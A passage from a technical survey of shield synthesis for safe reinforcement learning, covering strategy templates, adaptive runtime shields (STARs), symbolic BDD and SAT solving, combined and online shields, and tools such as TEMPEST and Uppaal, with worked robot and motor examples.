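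Another approach is to measure permissiveness. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) counts the transitions that a strategy blocks, or adds up their weights, and takes the average over a play. The paper shows that the corresponding decision problem is in both NP and coNP. Designers can use this measure to compare strategies, but they still have to choose the weights.

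### Deadlines and blocked dead ends

The most direct remedy is to set a deadline for reaching the goal. This turns the goal into a safety property, so a most permissive strategy exists again. If the robot is 10 steps from the shelf and has 60 steps to reach it, the shield lets it wait for 50 and then makes it walk straight there. This works only if the robot can guarantee that it will meet the deadline.

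A weaker remedy is to block only the actions that put the goal out of reach. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. The shield leaves every other choice to the agent, so the agent reaches the goal only if it eventually tries the actions that lead there. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent does, because it picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step.

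"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Suppose the robot's policy always heads back to the charger, but in 10% of steps the robot picks one of the two directions at random. Each step then moves it towards the shelf with probability 5% and towards the charger with probability 95% (on the charger, moving back means staying put). The robot will reach the shelf with probability 1, but on average this takes about 7 trillion steps, or more than 200,000 years at one step per second. Engineers often switch exploration off after training, which removes even this guarantee.

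### Putting a price on waiting and on interfering

A shield can also weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of interfering. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), a shield can overwrite the commands of a traffic-light controller at a single junction. The model is a Markov decision process with one cost for poor performance and another for interference. The simplest interference cost is 1 for every changed command and 0 otherwise. The shield minimises a weighted long-run average of the two costs.

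Suppose a controller never gives a side road green. A waiting car costs $1-\lambda$ per second, and each changed command costs $\lambda$. One changed command lets the car through, and the next car arrives ten seconds later. If the shield never intervenes, the average cost is $1-\lambda$ per second. If it intervenes whenever a car arrives, the average is $\lambda/10$. Intervening is cheaper as long as

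$$\lambda < \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91.$$

Above that value, the optimal shield keeps the side road's light red forever. Costs therefore guarantee the goal only if the engineer sets a high enough cost for waiting, and the calculation holds only for the probabilities in the model.

Such shields can still be useful in practice. In one traffic simulation, a learned controller got stuck and kept the main road on red, and a cost-based shield got traffic moving again by changing only 20 commands. The shield did this without a requirement that each direction must eventually get green, since its costs only penalised unequal queues.

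The optimal shield can always treat the same situation the same way. In the example, it overrides the controller either as soon as a car arrives or never. It doesn't wait to see whether the controller will act, although one would want a shield that interferes as little as possible to do so.

### Strategy templates

A more recent approach keeps the agent's freedom to wait by describing winning behaviour with conditions on the whole infinite run. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, call a set of such conditions a strategy template. It contains three kinds of condition:

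- The agent never takes an unsafe action.
- The agent takes a co-live action only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of actions, possibly in different states. If the agent visits those states infinitely often, it takes actions from the group infinitely often.

For a pure safety rule, the first kind is enough, and the template is the familiar maximally permissive strategy. For a goal that the agent must reach again and again, the algorithm first finds the winning region and marks as unsafe every action that leaves it. It then works outwards from the goal through layers of states. The actions that lead from the nearest layer to the goal form one live group, those from the next layer to the nearest form another, and so on. In the corridor, each group consists of the forward move in a single cell. The algorithm takes $O(nm)$ time for a game with $n$ states and $m$ transitions, the same as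 the standard algorithm for solving such a game.

Templates also cover parity games, in which every state has a number and the agent wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Any temporal-logic formula can be translated into such a game using automata. The running time again matches that of a standard solver, Zielonka's algorithm, but it grows exponentially with how many different numbers the game uses.

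The corridor's template allows the robot to wait any finite number of steps in each cell, so it includes "wait $n$ steps, then go" for every $n$. This doesn't contradict the argument against a most permissive strategy, because the template is not a list of actions to allow at the current step. No finite wait violates the template, so something still has to decide when the robot moves forward.

A template also does not capture every winning strategy. In a small example adapted from Anand and colleagues, a robot can take a reliable road to its goal or try a shortcut, where a guard either lets it through or sends it back. The robot tries the shortcut first and takes the reliable road only if the guard has just sent it back. This strategy always works, but the template rules it out because the template's live group contains only the reliable road, which the robot never uses if the guard lets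 it through every time. Their paper credits Baier and colleagues with templates that capture all winning strategies but are more complicated and take longer to compute.

### How STARs turn a template into a shield

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields, which determine when to intervene by gradually raising the probability of the live actions. These shields are post-posed and work on a trained policy that outputs a probability for each action. Building one requires the graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

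Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in the current state. The shield first computes

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The counter $c_a$ records how often the agent has taken the co-live action $a$. The counter $c_H$ records how often the agent has visited the starting states of $H$ since it last took an action from $H$. The shield replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

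The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ determines how quickly the shield intervenes when the agent makes no progress towards its goal. The table shows the chance that the corridor robot moves towards the shelf, with $\theta = 0.01$.

| Visits to the cell since the last forward move | $\gamma = 0.01$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 91.4% |

Because of the threshold, a move that is very likely eventually becomes certain. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the probability of moving back falls to 1% after 940 visits, and the shield then removes that option. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this takes 9,400 visits. So for fixed parameters the shield does have a deadline, counted in visits, which it approaches gradually. An engineer can also change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for instance raising it when the battery is low and the goal is a charging station.

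With a strong setting, $\gamma = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the corridor robot turns back on its first visit to each cell, moves forward on its second, and keeps alternating. It takes 110 steps to get from the charger to the shelf, compared with 10 by the direct route and about 7 trillion for the unshielded robot.

### What the theorems guarantee

The correctness theorem assumes that the policy gives every action a positive probability and that the run starts in the winning region. Under these assumptions, every shielded run reaches the goal as required if the engineer computed the template against an adversarial environment, and a run does so with probability 1 if the template treats the environment as random. The proof considers each of the three kinds of condition. Unsafe actions have probability 0, a co-live action drops to probability 0 after about $1/\gamma$ uses, and the counter of a neglected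 live group grows until the probabilities of the alternatives fall below $\theta$.

Minimal interference is harder to define, for the reasons given above. Anand and colleagues instead compare the shielded policy with the original one. For any length $l$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ for which the shield lowers the probability of every $l$-step history that can still lead to success by at most $\varepsilon$. These values depend on $l$, so the guarantee covers only the early part of a run.

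The paper also proves two results about reward. If every state is winning, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there are parameters that keep the loss of discounted reward below $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weak because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward earned after 1,000 steps counts for less than 0.005% of its value. A shield can therefore barely intervene for 1,000 steps and then start enforcing the goal. The paper calls this approach trivial and leaves discounted rewards out of its experiments.

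The result for average reward also requires that the agent can get from every state to every other. Every part of the run counts equally, so if the robot loses 20 steps' worth of reward on each trip to the shelf and makes one trip every 2,000 steps, it loses about 1% overall. But it could lose all its reward if a door locked behind it on the way. The result for general parity goals adds the condition that the agent can always get from a state with an odd number to one with a higher even number.

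But the paper concedes that under these conditions the policy would already reach the goal infinitely often with probability 1 without a shield, as in the case of the corridor robot. The shield's practical benefit is therefore that the agent reaches its goal more often, which is in tension with the reward theorem's need for a small $\gamma$.

A further theorem concerns how often the agent reaches the goal, but the bound in its proof shrinks exponentially with the number of live groups and is very weak for moderate parameters. For ten groups, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.01$, it is about $10^{-27}$. Real runs should do far better, since the bound assumes the longest possible delay in every layer, but the bound can't be relied on when the robot must reach the shelf by a set time. An explicit deadline would be better in that case, if the robot can guarantee to meet one.

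### The robot experiments

Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward without regard to the goal, then added the shield and let the robot run for 100,000 steps. The rewarding area was far from the goal in 189 grids (70% to 90% of the grid's side length away) and close to it in the other 194 (10% to 20%).

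At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often than a robot whose policy was simply made more random. This naive method could not raise the frequency of visits above a very low level, because the extra randomness sent the robot wandering over the whole grid. Raising $\gamma$ in the shield led to more visits but less reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the goal was far away.

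This is good evidence that guiding the robot works better than perturbing its behavior, but the baseline is weak. The most closely related tools were not accessible, so there is no comparison with a cost-based shield. A comparison with a simple deadline would also have been informative, since an engineer could use one on these grids without new theory.

In a second demonstration, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield steered it towards the pad. Anand and colleagues provide recordings of this but no success rates.

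When the transition graph is small and known, STARs largely solve this problem. They guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, and an engineer can accept less reward to make it visit the goal more often. Continuous systems like the lander pose a further problem, because an abstraction that is good enough to keep the agent safe may not be good enough to ensure progress.

Suppose a corridor is divided into 10-metre cells and a robot moves 4 metres per step. A step forward may end in the same cell or the next, so a sound model must allow both. An adversarial environment can then keep the robot in the first cell forever, so the robot has no winning strategy in the model, although the real robot leaves the cell within three steps. If the next cell is random instead, the robot gets out with probability 1. But the model may also contain a transition across a gap that the real robot can never cross,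 and the shield could then send the robot to the edge of that gap again and again.

Guaranteeing safety requires a model that includes every transition that might exist, but guaranteeing progress requires one that includes only transitions that do exist. Anand and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding abstractions that meet both requirements and still allow one to measure interference. Their lander shield uses a grid laid over a continuous state space, so the correctness theorem applies to the grid but not automatically to the lander.

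## Computing shields for large state spaces

Anand and colleagues tested their shields on grids with at most 169 cells and one moving robot. Each additional moving object multiplies the number of game states by the number of positions it can occupy. On a 10 by 10 grid, a robot and $k$ other objects have $100^{k+1}$ possible arrangements. If each can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, each arrangement has $5^{k+1}$ transitions, ignoring the edges of the grid. The table shows how long the linear-time algorithm would take at 100 million transitions per second.

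| Other moving objects | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | $2.5 \times 10^5$ | 0.0025 s |
| 2 | $10^6$ | $1.3 \times 10^8$ | about 1 s |
| 3 | $10^8$ | $6.3 \times 10^{10}$ | 10 minutes |
| 4 | $10^{10}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{13}$ | 3.6 days |
| 5 | $10^{12}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 5 years |

Any memory the rule needs multiplies these figures again. For instance, the limit of two steps on a bomb triples them. Larger cells would reduce the figures, but an engineer can't leave any object the robot might hit out of the model.

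### Sets of states as Boolean formulas

Symbolic algorithms encode each state as a string of bits, and a set of states as a Boolean function that is true for exactly the strings in the set, so they don't have to list the states one by one. Six positions on the grid take 48 bits, four for each row and four for each column. The set of arrangements with the robot in the left half of the grid has 500 billion members, but its function is a short test on the four bits of the robot's column.

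A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a function as a graph. Each node branches on one bit, and every path tests the bits in the same fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". Identical parts of the graph appear only once. For a given order, each set has exactly one diagram, so an algorithm can easily check whether the set in a fixed-point computation has stopped changing.

The controllable predecessors then become a formula with quantifiers. Let $x$ be the state bits, $e$ the environment's bits, which encode the label, and $a$ the agent's bits:

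$$\mathrm{CPre}(X)(x) = \forall e\, \exists a\; X(\delta(x,e,a)).$$

The algorithm removes "there is an $a$" for a single bit by substituting 0 and then 1 for $a$ and joining the two results with "or". It removes "for every $e$" the same way, but joins the results with "and". It starts with the innermost quantifier, so it removes the agent's bits first.

### One iteration on a small game

Suppose a motor has a cooling fan that can't start while the motor is under load. The state has two bits, $h$ (the motor is hot) and $c$ (the fan is running). Each second, the environment chooses whether there is a load ($e=1$), and the agent then chooses whether it wants the fan on ($a=1$). The next state is

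$$h' = e, \qquad c' = a \land (c \lor \neg e).$$

The fan must be running whenever the motor is hot, so the safe states are $X_0 = \neg h \lor c$, three of the four. To compute $\mathrm{CPre}(X_0)$, the algorithm first replaces $h$ and $c$ by their next values:

$$\neg e \lor \big(a \land (c \lor \neg e)\big) \;=\; \neg e \lor (a \land c).$$

Setting $a$ to 0 gives $\neg e$ and setting it to 1 gives $\neg e \lor c$, so removing the agent's bit leaves $\neg e \lor c$. Setting $e$ to 0 makes this true and setting it to 1 gives $c$, so removing the environment's bit leaves $c$. The new set is

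$$X_1 = (\neg h \lor c) \land c = c.$$

The iteration removed the state where the motor is cool and the fan is off, because a load could arrive before the fan starts. A second iteration gives $c$ again, so the winning region contains the two states where the fan is running. Substituting the next values into $c$ gives $a \land (c \lor \neg e)$, which reduces to $a$ inside the winning region. The shield therefore never lets the agent switch the fan off.

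If the state had 46 more bits that didn't affect the fan, the calculation would be the same, although $c$ would then describe about 140 trillion states.

### Variable order and its limits

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its bits. One example is the set of states in which two objects are in the same place, where each position has $n$ bits. If the order alternates between the two positions, the diagram compares them bit by bit and needs $3n$ branching nodes. If all bits of the first position come first, the diagram needs a separate path for every value of that position, and the number of nodes is $3 \cdot 2^n - 3$. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, where $n = 20$, the first order needs 60 nodes and the second needs more than three million.

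Finding the best order is a hard problem, so tools use heuristics and often reorder the bits while they run. The middle bit of the product of two numbers has an exponentially large diagram under every order, which is a problem for models that multiply varying quantities, such as speed and reaction time. A diagram can also grow too large partway through the computation even if the winning region has a simple description.

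### SAT solvers and the synthesis competition

A SAT solver searches for bit values that make a formula true. A typical SAT-based method for safety games uses two solvers. The first searches for a state in the current set and an environment move that might defeat the agent, and the second searches for an agent move that counters it. If there is none, the algorithm works out which bits of the state caused the failure and removes all states with the same values for those bits.

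In the motor game, the first solver might return a cool motor, a stopped fan and a load. The second solver finds no answer. The motor's temperature doesn't affect this failure, so the algorithm removes every state with a stopped fan in one step. The method avoids building a diagram of all predecessors, but it can be slow if most failures generalise to only a few states.

Tool developers have compared these methods in a competition called SYNTCOMP, which at first covered only safety games. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) concluded that SAT-based methods were competitive on at least some kinds of problem. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) reports that four of the six tools in the safety track used decision diagrams and differed mainly in their optimisations. One of the four, SafetySynth, returned the next year in two configurations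 that differed only in how they reorder bits, according to *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017).

*The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019) reports that SafetySynth and AbsSynthe, both based on binary decision diagrams, competed to solve the most problems. The SAT-based Demiurge ranked first for small solutions and solved very many problems that no other tool could, so an engineer with a hard game should try both approaches. The ranking for small solutions matters less for shields because it rewards a compact controller that follows one strategy, while a shield needs the whole winning region.

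### Combining shields at run time

One could also solve a separate game for each moving object, with only 10,000 states each, and permit only the actions that every shield permits. But separate shields can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action, as with the tank's shields for the water level and the valve.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute the most permissive shield for each rule in advance and intersect the shields when they know which rules apply. The shields can conflict, leaving a state with no action that all of them permit. To repair this, they solve another safety game, in which every action that some shield blocks leads to an error state. This removes states with no action left, then the actions that could lead there, and so on. The result is the most permissive shield for all the rules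 together, because a strategy that obeys all of them can only use actions that every separate shield permits. Solving this game is faster than solving one for the combined rules from scratch because the separate shields have already removed most of the unsafe transitions.

This saves work when there are many rules, but not when there are many moving objects. The repair only works if the shields share one state space, and with several moving objects that space would again be the full product. If the other objects are agents with their own shields, each shield may be able to rely on what the others guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer cite work by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling that takes this approach.

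Corsi and colleagues designed their method for a robot that discovers stationary obstacles as it drives. The robot sees a square area around itself, which the coarsest of their three grids divides into 20 by 20 cells. They solve 400 games, one for each cell that might contain an obstacle, instead of the $2^{400}$ needed to prepare a shield for every possible set of obstacles. On this grid, building the abstraction took 2 minutes 12 seconds and solving the games took a minute. On the finest grid, each of these two stages took more than nine minutes. Their implementation uses decision diagrams and applies the quantifiers above in the opposite order because the agent moves first in their game.

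They tested the shields on 70 random navigation tasks for each grid. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so in practice the robot would often have to stop and wait.

The robot may also already be in a losing state when a new shield is computed, because an obstacle has just come into view. To guard against this, each shield treats everything beyond the visible area as unsafe. If the new shield has no safe action for the current state, the robot continues under the old one, which still keeps it inside an area known to be free. The proof assumes the obstacles do not move. In some simulations, the robot stayed safe but got stuck.

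### Rules that compare numbers

Bits suit quantities with a limited range. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields for rules about numbers without dividing their range into cells. In their main example, the environment picks any integer $x$, the agent answers with an integer $y$, and the rule is

$$G\Big(\big(x < 10 \to X(y > 9)\big) \land \big(x \ge 10 \to y \le x\big)\Big).$$

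Only the comparisons $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y \le x$ matter here. For each $x$, the algorithm works out which combinations of truth values the agent can bring about, then groups the values of $x$ that allow the same combinations. This gives three groups.

| Environment's number | Options for the agent's number |
|---|---|
| $x \ge 10$ | at most 9; from 10 to $x$; above $x$ |
| $x = 9$ | at most 9; above 9 |
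| $x < 9$ | at most $x$; from $x+1$ to 9; above 9 |

An ordinary Boolean game with three environment moves therefore replaces the infinite one. At run time, the shield determines which group the current $x$ belongs to and looks up the permitted options. If the agent's number fits none of them, a constraint solver finds a number that fits one. For example, if the environment picks 5 and then 10, the agent's second number must be above 9 and at most 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield outputs 10 instead.

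The algorithm can save time by omitting the group $x<9$, because $x=9$ is the worse case, leaving the agent fewer options. The shield stays safe but interferes more. For example, if the environment picks 0 after a number of 10 or more, the rule allows any answer, but this shield would overrule 2, which is an option only in the omitted group. Grouping can also take a lot of computation. Five comparisons have up to 32 combinations of true and false, which can form about 4.3 billion sets, although most of these can't occur.

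Rodríguez and colleagues tested their shields on 13 specifications from *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which handles real-valued signals. The new shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.557 for the older ones. When the solver also had to find the safe number closest to the agent's, the average rose only to 0.171 milliseconds. These times are per decision and exclude synthesis.

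This logic only allows comparisons between numbers from the same time step, so it can't express that the tank's level rises by at most 2 litres from one second to the next. A shield for the tank therefore still needs cells or some other model of the physics.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

The method of Cano and colleagues stores histories of $k$ positions to limit the $k$-th derivative of a vehicle's position. They prove that some games need histories this long by constructing one in which the environment shows the agent one of two signals, sends it through $k-1$ identical cells and then requires it to repeat the signal. An agent that stores fewer than $k$ states remembers only the identical cells, so it must guess the signal.

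With $|S|$ positions there are $|S|^k$ such histories, but most are physically impossible. If the vehicle can reach at most $B$ positions in one step, at most $|S| \cdot B^{k-1}$ histories can occur, and the algorithm needs to examine only those.

Their second method works level by level. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall, then adds the speed limit, then the acceleration limit, and so on. At each level it considers only histories whose most recent part was winning at the level below. This gives the same shield as solving all the levels at once, because a further limit on acceleration can't make a vehicle safe if it is already too fast to stop in time.

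The table shows synthesis times in seconds, with a limit of 60 seconds, and how many candidate histories the lower levels removed.

| Grid | Storing $k+1$ positions | Storing $k$ positions | Level by level | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 × 41 | 39.7 | 1.92 | 1.37 | none |
| 21 × 21 | 46.5 | 5.44 | 6.52 | none, then 59% at the last level |
| 471 × 121 | over 60 | 48.1 | 19.1 | about 90% |
| 541 × 121 | over 60 | over 60 | 24.3 | about 90% |
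| 541 × 121, looser limits | over 60 | over 60 | over 60 | none |

Most of the gain on the small grids comes from storing one position fewer. Working level by level helps most when the early limits are strict, and it was the only method to finish on the fourth benchmark. On the last benchmark, which has a faster vehicle and looser limits, it removed nothing and ran out of time like the other methods. The prototype lists histories explicitly, so decision diagrams might let it handle larger problems.

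### What the tools take in and produce

Engineers rarely have to program these algorithms themselves. The main tools differ mostly in the models they accept.

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST | a Markov decision process or stochastic game in the modelling language PRISM, and a safety property | a table of permitted actions |
| TempestPy | the same, plus a risk threshold and a function from observations to model states | a shield around a standard Python learning environment |
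| MiniGridSafe | a grid environment with hazards or other agents | a PRISM model of it |
| Uppaal Coshy | a model with clocks, differential equations and random events, a safety property, and a range and number of cells for each variable | the permitted actions for each cell |
| Uppaal Stratego | the same model, a cost and a shield | a learned strategy that obeys the shield |

Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 workflow connects the first three. MiniGridSafe, their extension of the grid library MiniGrid, generates the PRISM model automatically. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action and passes the permitted actions to the learning algorithm. The model matches the environment because the same definition produces both, so the user needs no function to translate observations. This removes the modelling work only for environments that already exist as MiniGrid code; a real warehouse would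 still need to be modelled.

If the grid contains other agents, the generated model is a game in which they act as adversaries. With a risk threshold of 0 and no time limit, the shield works like the classical one, except that in losing states it permits the least risky actions. TEMPEST lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan a symbolic version.

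Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate the two Uppaal tools on their bouncing ball. Stratego first learned a strategy with the sole aim of minimising the number of hits. That strategy never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. Coshy then built the shield with 1.43 million cells, and with that shield in place Stratego learned to keep the ball moving with about 35 hits in two minutes.

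The user also has to decide whether to treat the ball leaving the grid's range as safe or unsafe. Treating it as safe makes the shield more permissive but gives no protection outside that range. If the user treats it as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast.

Storing permitted actions for 1.43 million cells can be a problem on a small embedded device. Another algorithm merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger boxes and stores them as a decision tree. It reduced the ball's shield to 2,972 boxes in 53 seconds and the voltage converter's from 136,800 cells to 571 boxes, without changing which actions either shield permits. But the merging happens after synthesis, so the solver still has to handle the full grid.

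### Solving only what lies ahead

An agent usually visits only a small part of a large state space, so a shield can do its computation while the agent runs. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where each snake moves through corridors and chooses a direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake is in a corridor, the shield builds a Markov decision process that models what could happen up to $h$ steps after the next crossing. It then computes the lowest achievable risk of a collision for each exit and blocks the risky exits before the snake arrives. If the opponent chooses a direction in the meantime, the shield can update its result.

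Over 200 timed runs per horizon, computing the shield always took less than a second up to $h=17$. At $h=20$ the slowest run took about three seconds, and near $h=30$ the average exceeded ten seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly depends on the length of the snakes, even though longer snakes have exponentially more possible configurations. Könighofer and colleagues compare this with an earlier shield by Jansen and colleagues for a similar map, which took about six hours to compute in advance with $h=10$. That shield covered only one opponent at a time, and the program combined the results during play.

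The times for *Snake* and for Jansen's shield are for probabilistic models, so they are not directly comparable with those for games. A game solver only decides whether each state is winning, while a probabilistic solver computes a number for each state and action. The competition results and the synthesis times from Corsi and colleagues and from Cano and colleagues are for games. Uppaal Coshy's 1.43 million cells also belong to a game. The ball's motion is partly random, but the tool records only which cells can come next. TEMPEST handles both kinds of model.

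Online computation has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits only agents that can wait for a late answer. It also works poorly when the agent has to decide at every step, because there is no corridor in which to compute. With $h=15$, the *Snake* agent never lost a training game through a collision, but with any finite horizon, every exit could still become dangerous just beyond that horizon. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring crossings.

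Model predictive shielding is an alternative that guarantees safety without a time limit. Before each action, it checks whether a fixed backup policy could afterwards bring the agent within $k$ steps to a state from which it can stay safe forever. Checking one policy takes much less computation than solving a game, but the shield blocks every action after which that particular policy would fail. For example, if a car's backup policy is to brake in a straight line, the shield never lets the car approach an obstacle so fast that it would have to swerve.
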